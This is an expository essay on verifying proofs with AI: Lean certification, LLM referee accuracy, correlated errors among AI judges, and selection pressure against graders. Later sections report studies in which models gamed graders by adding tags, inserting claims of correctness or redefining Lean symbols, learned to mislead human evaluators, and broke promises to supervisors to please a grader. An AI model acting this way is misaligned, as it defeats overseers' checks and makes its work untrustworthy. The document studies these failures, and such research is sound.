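Certification is enough for a supervisor who has to decide whether to accept the theorem. Sutherland, who called the result "an historic moment", could establish without following the argument that the code proves the hypothesis. People still had to understand the statement, but specialists had done that before the proof existed. Oversight was possible here because human judgement was needed only for the two-line statement and not for the proof, which nobody could read.

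However, a certificate covers only its exact statement. Alpöge expects his method to also prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions. The Lean files don't help a supervisor judge whether he is right. Someone who understood why the proof works could tell whether it relies on anything special to Dirichlet L-functions, and so judge whether the extension is plausible before a formal proof arrives.

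Readers must also rely on understanding alone when a proof is written in prose. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, and readers had to follow its argument to judge it.

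## What language models catch in ordinary written proofs

Masullo's argument is written in prose, like most mathematics, so a proof assistant's kernel cannot check it. A language model can comment on any line of a prose proof, but some of its objections will be mistaken, and it may miss a step that fails.

### How a model referees prose

The simplest method is a single reading. Someone gives the model a manuscript and asks whether the proof is correct, and the model reasons about it and returns a verdict. Its output is partly random, so a second reading of the same text may give a different verdict. A single reading also has to cover every step, and the model may pass over a line that it would have questioned if asked about it alone.

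In step-by-step grading, the model receives the proof as numbered steps and labels each one correct or incorrect. This is hard even for recent models. On the test set in *LeanPRM* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 71.7% and 80.3% for exact step labels. The grader also has to judge how much an error matters. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had experts label 888 AI-written proofs. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because such proofs often contain a harmless slip before the step where the proof fails.

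Users can also combine the verdicts from repeated readings. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, had a model read each proof 16 times and recorded the share of readings that rejected it. The user chooses how large that share must be to reject the proof, from a single reading to all 16. Combining readings makes the verdict depend less on chance, but the benefit levelled off as the number of readings grew to 64. If a model approves a wrong step in nine readings out of ten, more readings only give a more precise estimate of that rate.

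Nie and colleagues built OSVerify, which uses two agents. The first looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter, always with the full text available. The second classifies each proposed error separately as imaginary, minor or substantial, repeating the classification 16 times. The system rejects the proof if any error gets enough votes for "substantial".

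Judging a specific objection should be easier than finding one. When scoring whole proofs, gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, rated a random wrong proof as more suspect than a random correct one 68% of the time. When scoring proposed errors, it separated the substantial ones from the rest 90% of the time.

A model can also translate parts of a proof into Lean. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for students of linear algebra. It breaks a student's proof into small claims, writes each claim in Lean and tries to prove it. If Lean accepts the proof of a claim and the translation is faithful, the claim is right. If the system finds no proof, the claim may be wrong, or the system may have failed to prove something true.

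### Why a counterexample needs no trust

All these methods leave the reader relying on the model's judgement, but a search for counterexamples can produce something the reader can check. Suppose a paper states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. This is true for every n from 0 to 39, so a referee who tries the first few values will find nothing wrong. If a model reports only that the proof lacks rigour, an editor has to decide whether to believe it. But if it gives n = 40 as a counterexample, the editor can calculate that 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41 and confirm that the statement is false without trusting the model.

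Castillo-Ramirez, who can confirm such a report in minutes, notes that the mistakes AI found for him include published theorems that have counterexamples. The method also works on a larger scale. Bernstein's list of errors in published proofs includes a paper of 28 October 2026 in which the company Axiom gives counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups.

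A faulty counterexample is just as easy to expose. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an AI system's objections to several papers by Leonhard Euler. One objection concerns infinite sums of powers of x that equal a finite expression. The system's counterexample is the sum of the powers with exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which equals (1 + x)/(1 − x³). The objection describes the gaps between these exponents as unbounded, but they are always 1 or 2. Nobody could have noticed this error if the system had reported only that Euler was wrong.

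If a theorem is true but its proof is wrong, as with Kempe's proof of the four color theorem, the theorem has no counterexample, so a search for counterexamples has to test lemmas and individual steps as well as the main theorem. A person also has to judge whether a counterexample matters, since many arise only because the author left out a condition that every specialist assumes.

### Audits of published papers

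MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, ran a large search for counterexamples in October 2026. Tim Gehrunger, who carried it out with Jasper Dekoninck and three others, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for explicit counterexamples. A second stage verified its findings and graded them by severity. The counts below are calculated from the team's published percentages.

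| Result of the search | Papers from January 2025 to July 2026 | Papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.9%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| All papers | 656 | 137 |

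Gehrunger considers it likely that some researchers had already run an AI check on their newer papers and corrected what it found. He adds that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, which may also explain part of the fall, because models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments that a model wrote.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop in major errors. If the earlier rate still applied, 137 papers would contain two or fewer major errors only about 1% of the time. The papers may have improved, or the referee may have become less effective. The fall in edge cases and minor errors fits both explanations. To tell them apart, experts would have to read a sample of the newer papers in which the referee found no errors.

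Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, give a better idea of how many of the mistakes a model reports are real. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid derivations, in 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research. One copy of the model listed mistakes, and another removed those it judged unfounded. Together they reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, just over half of them in mathematics, and at least one mistake in all but 19 papers.

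The researchers then examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. They agreed less with the checker about which mistakes were important. It marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive and the researchers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists. To measure misses, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers by members of the team. The checker found 60% of these, and 67% of those in mathematics or formulas.

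The 83% figure may be too high for papers in general, because every paper in the sample had at least one flag that the checker marked as substantive. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false flags on clean copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. A panel judged 30% of them clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Part of the difference from Bianchi's result is expected, since a checker has fewer chances to be right when a paper has fewer real errors.

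Rivin's audit covers far more papers, but he does not report how many of the flags a person confirmed. His system works out its own proof of a result and compares it with the published one. It reports errors in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis and 3.6% in geometric topology. Rivin gives the total as over 37,000 papers in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, while the papers in his table of error rates add up to about 49,000. The error rate for category theory is 0% in some passages and 6.1% in others. The system reports errors in seven papers by Euler, but for four of them the verdict is that both Euler and the model were wrong. The reported percentages are best read as flag rates. The true error rates could be much lower, or higher if the system misses many errors.

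### Miss rates and false alarms on research mathematics

Audits reveal little about the errors that models miss, because nobody knows which unflagged papers contain errors. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using texts whose errors people have already identified.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on their own language models, introduces MathErrataBench, one of the newest benchmarks. It contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known errors. Most of these are known because the authors corrected them in a later version. For example, one theorem states that an approximation error shrinks like h⁴, where h is a step size, but the formula gives only h³, so halving the step divides the approximation error by 8 instead of 16.

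GPT-6 Astra missed 22.6% of the known errors, but only 2 of the 47 serious ones. An error is serious if it cannot be fully repaired without an essentially new proof or a major loss. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 46.2% of all errors and 19.1% of the serious ones, and GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, missed 48.5% and 10.6%. On average, the 11 models in the test found 50% of the errors in formal results, but only 35% of the sentences that overstate what was proved. A proof assistant would not catch such overstatements.

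MathErrataBench gives no false alarm rate, because its scoring ignores reports that match no known error. This favours models that report a lot. Astra made about 15 reports per paper, while the other models made between 2 and 7. Astra's reports, roughly 3,000 in total, found 555 of the known errors. Many of the rest could be real errors that the authors never corrected, or they could be false alarms that would waste days of a referee's time.

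Nie and colleagues measured how often checking methods reject correct proofs and accept wrong ones, using proofs of research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. The set contains 59 wrong proofs and 35 correct ones (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). They limited how many correct proofs a method may reject, then measured how many wrong ones it still accepted. The table gives these miss rates.

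| Method | gpt-oss-120b, at most 5% false alarms | gpt-oss-120b, at most 10% | gpt-5-mini, at most 5% | gpt-5-mini, at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 57.3% |
| Vote of 16 readings | 64.1% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 50.8% |
| OSVerify | 42.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 37.7% | 37.3% | not tested | not tested |

A miss rate of 100% means that a single reading raised so many false alarms that the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof. OSVerify does clearly better than voting, but it still accepts more than a third of the wrong proofs. The researchers deliberately chose weak models to imitate a referee checking proofs beyond its ability, so current models should do better. But they set the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test, which makes the results look better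 than they are. With only 35 correct proofs, a limit of 5% allows just one false alarm.

They limited false alarms because they were considering AI systems that produce many attempts at an open problem. Correct attempts are rare, so rejecting one is a serious loss. Suppose 1 attempt in 20 is correct and a method raises false alarms on 5% of correct proofs, the most allowed. At the rates for gpt-oss-120b, experts would read about 14 accepted proofs for every correct one after a vote, and about 9 after OSVerify. A supervisor who plans to rely on accepted proofs without reading them needs a firm limit on misses instead.

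A much smaller test gave better results. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that checked 21 proofs step by step. It caught all 10 invalid proofs, while three simpler methods repeatedly accepted some of them. But a checker that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The agent accepted only 8 of the 11 valid proofs. It objected to one of the other three because the proof divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated conditions allow to be zero. The human expert had assumed they were positive, as they typically are in that field. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on how much an author may leave unsaid, which mathematicians disagreed about in the experiment by Inglis and his colleagues.

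### What a measured pair of rates implies

Kong and colleagues ran the largest of these tests with both rates, although its 888 proofs are at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. The last column shows how often a model rejected a wrong proof and gave the right reason.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
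| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

Among these models, those with lower miss rates mostly have higher false alarm rates. Stronger models have since overtaken all of them. The test is also harder than a typical set of proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated AI readings disagreed.

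Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 manuscripts are wrong. At the rates in the first row, GPT-5.5 would accept 53 of them, along with 631 correct ones, so 7.8% of the accepted manuscripts would be wrong. It would also reject 147 wrong manuscripts and 169 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistaken. Claude Opus 4.8 would reject only 105 manuscripts, and about 72% of those rejections would be right, but 13.9% of the manuscripts it accepted would be wrong. An editor who wants to trust the accepted manuscripts should prefer GPT-5.5, though one who wants a short list of likely errors might prefer Claude Opus 4.8.

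Requiring a proof to pass several readings catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. Kong and colleagues trained their own model, which accepts a proof only if it passes all eight readings. GPT-5.5 accepts 78.9% of correct proofs in a single reading, so if its readings were independent, only about 15% would pass all eight (0.789⁸). The expert-labelled proofs used to train Kong and colleagues' model were skewed towards wrong ones, which could have biased it towards rejection, so the team added about 1,200 repaired proofs.

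False alarms also become more likely as proofs get longer, as the results for LeanSide show. Guo and colleagues collected 137 proofs from student sessions over 13 weeks, and experts judged 56 of them fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it wrongly faulted 27% of the correct proofs. Yet it misjudged only about 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. The proofs averaged between eight and nine steps, and if such mistakes were independent, a 4% rate would affect about 29% of proofs of that length. A paper with 100 steps would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm.

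Most of LeanSide's false alarms were true steps that it failed to prove, often because the student had used an unusual approach. It very rarely accepted a wrong proof. But its translations were less faithful where the student had made a mistake, and experts found that 22 of the 117 wrong steps had changed meaning in translation. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the Lean version would not compile, and the system sometimes corrected the mistake without flagging the change.

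### When the human label is wrong

All these rates depend on people having labelled the proofs correctly, and labels can be wrong. In Mei and Douglas's test of formal statements, 41 statements labelled "correct" had real defects.

A mistaken label can make a good referee look worse than it is. If experts overlook an error and label a proof correct, a model that finds the error appears to have raised a false alarm. If 5% of the proofs labelled correct are in fact wrong, a perfect referee would seem to have a false alarm rate of 5%, the most allowed in the stricter half of Nie and colleagues' test. As models improve, a larger share of their measured false alarms may be correct objections, and people have to examine individual disagreements to find out.

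### Why "no error found" is weaker evidence

A reader can check an objection that names a line and explains the fault. If the objection is wrong, the reader has lost some time but knows as much about the proof as before. A report that finds no errors gives the reader no specific line to check. A careful referee and one that skipped the hard lemma may return the same report, and the reader can tell them apart only by knowing how often each misses errors in papers of this kind.

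Repeated clean reports can also be misleading. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also worked on a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs. Nie and colleagues add that human readers had missed it too.

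If each of the twelve rounds had a 27% chance of missing the error, like GPT-5.5 in the test above, and the rounds were independent, all twelve would have missed it about once in eight million cases. The rounds were evidently far from independent, and models that share a weakness will miss the same step however often they read it. Something similar happened with Q. Tang's AI-assisted manuscript on a 2022 conjecture. After a first repair, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the proof.

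These cases come from OSVerify's developers, who have an interest in reporting its successes, but their results on papers by others support the same conclusion. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the developers gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. The main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision, so a report of no errors from OpenAI's models would have been wrong about the proofs even though the theorems were correct.

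A model's report of an error is strong evidence only once somebody has confirmed the specific error. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with an adequate reason, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a mistaken or incomplete explanation. An author who received such an explanation might refute it and wrongly conclude that the proof was fine.

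Clean reports will also become less informative as more authors check their drafts with AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the authors use a model that finds the errors in 147 of them, which they repair. That leaves 53 wrong papers. If a journal then runs the same model and it misses the same errors, all 53 get a second clean report, and the share of wrong papers stays at 5.3%.

Castillo-Ramirez proposes that journals offer an AI check at submission and have referees examine any concrete objections it raises. Referees would then start with claims they can settle, but someone would still need to read a manuscript that drew no objections.

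## When the checker shares the author's blind spots

A journal should catch more errors if it checks a paper with a different model from the author's than if it uses the same one. How many more it catches depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two AI referees each miss 30% of wrong proofs. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). To allow for dependence, let m be the miss rate and r the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if one referee's miss makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share of wrong proofs that both miss is

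m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds that of independent referees. It reaches its maximum, m(1 − m), when both referees miss exactly the same errors, and r is the fraction of that maximum that occurs. With m = 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of errors that both referees miss from 9% to 19.5%. The second referee then catches only 35% of the errors that the first one missed, compared with 70% for an independent referee.

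The model that writes a proof is often the first to check it. Once it has corrected every mistake it can find, the mistakes that remain are the ones it overlooks. *QED* (2026) describes a system for writing research proofs that at first used one model to write and check, in separate sessions. The checker often overlooked subtle flaws in proofs by the same model, so the developers made the checking stage more independent.

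### How alike the mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated readers would agree more often than by chance. But accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies.

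When one model grades another's answers, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Judges have therefore overrated models weaker than themselves. They have also underrated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

Raw agreement exaggerates the similarity of good models. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance and counted two different wrong answers as disagreement. They had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example,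 Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen 41% on the multiple-choice version, which had a key. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made mistakes more similar to one another's.

Two studies measured how shared blind spots affect panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses.

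| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 68% | 72.0% | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: small open models | 5 | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| The same study: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
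| The same study: six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 91.5% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last column comes from a standard formula in survey statistics. If n judges have an average correlation of r, their average error rate varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. When r is 0.39, this number cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many similar judges are added. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

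The three leading models made few errors, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Part of this may come from wrong labels. Suppose each judge disagrees with the labels on 8% of items, 3% of the labels are wrong, and the judges' own mistakes are independent. Nearly all the judges will disagree with a wrong label, which alone creates an apparent correlation of about 0.32 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the labels hardly affected their results, but they tested this on the small open models, which make many more errors of their own.

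None of these tests used research proofs, and nobody seems to have measured r for them. The nearest evidence concerns competition mathematics. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers and found that at least six of the eight had accepted a third of them.

On such problems, voting can increase the share of wrong answers accepted. Iyengar found that a majority of nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for one call to a randomly chosen judge. The majority also accepted more correct answers, 95.5% compared with 93.1%. On a set of hard science questions, by contrast, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting amplifies whichever verdict is already more common. If each independent reading has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong proof, a majority of nine accepts it 27% of the time, but if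 the chance is 60%, the majority accepts it 73% of the time.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI judges on university mathematics, includes an algebra exercise whose statement is false. Some models "proved" it by claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. They don't. If they did, some sum of multiples of x and y would equal 1, because x and y have no common factor, but every such sum is zero at the origin. Human graders gave these proofs 0, while nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. The models that wrote the proofs and the models that judged them had apparently both assumed that a statement set as an exercise must be true.

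### Submitting until something passes

Even a low miss rate gives little protection against an author who can keep trying. If a referee misses 5% of wrong proofs and an author submits 50 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming independent verdicts. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%. In practice the verdicts are not independent, because a referee may object to the same false lemma every time. But an author who receives the objections can reword the lemma or hide the gap somewhere else.

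More attempts do not make an accepted proof more trustworthy. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is correct, and the referee accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 90 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones pass, so about 15% of the accepted proofs are correct. An author who stops at the first acceptance has the same 15% chance of being right whether it came on the second attempt or the two hundredth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that, in general, no amount of computing can raise the accuracy of accepted answers above the ceiling set by these rates.

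One study tested computer programs, using a short set of tests as the referee and a longer set to find out which programs were really correct. When the study penalized wrong programs that passed the short set, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because a program that passed was too likely to be wrong.

Among programs that passed the short tests, those by weaker models also failed the longer tests more often. Yet Iyengar found in the same data that a wrong program is more likely to pass the short tests if a stronger model wrote it. About 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed them, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Both findings can hold because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. A miss rate measured on a weak author's mistakes may therefore greatly understate the miss rate on a strong author's.

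### Training against a grader

Reinforcement learning repeats the same selection many thousands of times. A model writes several proofs of each statement, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the high-scoring ones. If the grader cannot distinguish a valid proof from a persuasive wrong one, the model learns to write both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar problem with human graders, who had three to ten minutes to judge an answer. Training on human preferences made a model's answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

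Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained the checker and the author together on school mathematics problems. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on solutions from both roles, including the latest deceptive ones, before the next round.

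Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. However, a prover trained only to get the right answer was more accurate, although people found its solutions hard to check. The method also relied on an answer key to provide the correct answer when the verifier was wrong, and open problems don't have one.

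Later projects trained models to write full proofs and replaced the answer key with a trained grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to predict the scores experts had given a first set of proofs. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason, so the team trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults existed. As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the team retrained the first grader on new proofs.

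In the last two rounds, repeated AI readings replaced experts as the source of labels. A proof counted as correct if no reading found a confirmed fault. If every reading missed a mistake, the next grader would have learned that the faulty step was valid. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Experts also graded the finished model's proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition and gave it 118 points out of 120. This is good evidence that a learned grader can improve real proofs at competition level, where experts can still check the outcome.

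Even a grader that takes little compute can help. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a grader that compared each proof with a detailed marking scheme for the problem. The model's scores rose in training and on two separate benchmarks.

With a weaker grader, scores can stop reflecting the quality of the work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a very small model judged answers to school problems. The judge's scores climbed steeply while true accuracy peaked early, and the trained model began to add extra brackets and web-page tags that fooled the judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that some answers earned higher scores because they included claims of being correct.

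A better grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares graders with a stronger reference panel on medical and scientific questions. When GPT-4o-mini did the grading, its scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the two sets of scores rose together. Even then, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the points for which the model had begun to earn credit.

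A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other's, this is reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

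The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. This test used two versions from one run, but results on 14 coding evaluations also moved towards the grader's preferences as training went on. A proof-writing model with this tendency might leave out different steps depending on what it expects each referee to notice.

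### Estimating what the checkers missed

Planting errors, as Bianchi and colleagues did, can also show roughly how many real errors a checker has missed. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a set of manuscripts, and a referee finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the referee finds 75% of them, so the manuscripts contained about 40 real errors. But with only 20 planted errors, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%, which would put the number of real errors between 33 and 60.

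Detection rates vary widely between systems. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, researchers planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. The three best systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while two reviewers built on open models found under 3% of all errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several systems found only 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. It had recorded some of the others in its working notes but left them out of the final review.

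The choice of planted errors matters as much as their number. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of a paper that reports a 2.25-fold speed-up in both its abstract and its results. The researchers plant an error by changing the figure in the abstract to 2.5, which a reader can find by comparing two sentences. An author's own mistake is often harder to find, because the author has written the rest of the paper to agree with it. Testing a referee on planted errors like this one would therefore make it look better than it is.

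A second method needs no planted errors. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes it to the mathematician George Pólya. Two reviewers read the same text separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ errors and k of these are the same, the estimated total is

n₁·n₂ / k

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer's list works like a set of planted errors, of which the first reviewer found 18 out of 24, or 75%. If the first reviewer found 75% of all errors, there are about 40 in total (30 ÷ 0.75). Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about 4 have not been found.

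The estimate is uncertain even when the reviewers are independent. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to estimate how many items two automatic searches missed, gives a correction for small samples and a formula for the margin of error. For the two reviewers here, the corrected estimate is still about 40 errors, but the total could plausibly be as high as 45, including 9 that neither reviewer found.

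Shared blind spots do more damage. If the text contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer could notice, all three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60 and 24 errors remain. Positive correlation always lowers the estimate in this way. Specialisation raises it, because if one reviewer checks the algebra and the other the citations, they will share few findings even if each is thorough. False alarms also inflate the lists, so someone has to confirm the errors before counting them.

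The two methods work better together. If both reviewers tend to miss the same planted errors, the estimate from their real findings is probably too low.

### When a weak checker is still useful

A checker that misses many errors can still help experts decide what to read. Let e be the share of manuscripts that are wrong, b the share that the checker flags for experts, and R the share of the wrong manuscripts that it flags. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves that the share of wrong manuscripts among those it does not flag is

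e(1 − R) / (1 − b)

If 200 of 1,000 manuscripts are wrong and the checker flags 200 for people to read, including 120 of the wrong ones, then 80 of the 800 unread manuscripts are wrong. The checker misses 40% of the errors, but it leaves 10% of the unread manuscripts wrong, compared with 20% if manuscripts were flagged at random. This is a real gain for a journal with too few referees, but it is not enough for a supervisor who needs the unread manuscripts to be almost free of errors.

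A weak model may also notice things that a strong one overlooks. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. The mixed panel was still less accurate than the three leading models on their own, because the small models cast so many wrong votes. Small models are probably more useful for raising specific objections that someone can check than for voting. Any checker is a better test of a model if nobody has used it to train that model or to choose among its attempts.

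### Why a sound kernel resists selection

Repeated submission and training both work by finding wrong proofs that a checker accepts. A sound kernel accepts no invalid proofs, no matter how many are submitted. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) says that verification has to come from a source that "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement".

Failed attempts at a formal proof take time but do not make a later success less trustworthy. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an answer only if another system can state it in Lean and prove it. That system confirmed about 30% of correct answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with sixteen. The wrong answers it still accepted came from the translation into Lean, not from Lean's logic.

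Real kernels have bugs, and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two of them. But an ordinary mistake in a proof almost never triggers such a bug, so a kernel with a rare fault is far safer than a judge that accepts one wrong proof in twenty. Developers can also repair a bug and check the stored proofs again. A learned judge has no short list of faults to repair, and training it on known mistakes may leave others that are just as easy to exploit.

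Selection can still exploit the software around the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes Lean proofs, whose success rate shot up after about 80 steps of training. The software checked that the code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. In Lean, a definition placed before a theorem can change what the theorem's symbols mean. After 100 steps, 97.6% of the model's proofs for 1,024 training problems passed these checks, but only 27.9% passed a stricter one that looked for such tricks. The developers added the stricter check to the training and restarted from step 80. This time, 48.7% of the model's proofs passed it at step 96.

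## Checking technical work that cannot be formalised

A sound kernel can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but most technical claims concern something outside logic. An engineer may claim that a program is safe to install, a biologist that a drug works, or an AI company that its model won't sabotage the work people give it. People can formalise parts of such claims but need other ways to check the rest.

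### What a proof about software covers

Verified software comes closest to mathematics, but a proof that a program meets its specification also relies on a mathematical model of the machine that runs it.

Suppose a program has to stop a train before a red signal. The engineers assume that the brakes slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, so a train travelling at 40 metres per second needs 40²/(2 × 1) = 800 metres to stop. They prove that the program always starts braking at least 900 metres before the signal. In autumn, wet leaves on the rails halve the braking force, and the train needs 1,600 metres. The proof is still valid, but the engineers' assumption about braking no longer holds, so 900 metres is too short.

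The proof of the seL4 operating system has the same kind of limit. In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but Fetzer's objection about hardware still applies. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let an ordinary program work out the contents of protected memory from tiny differences in timing. If the model of the machine leaves out timing, nobody can state this leak in the model or prove that it does not occur.

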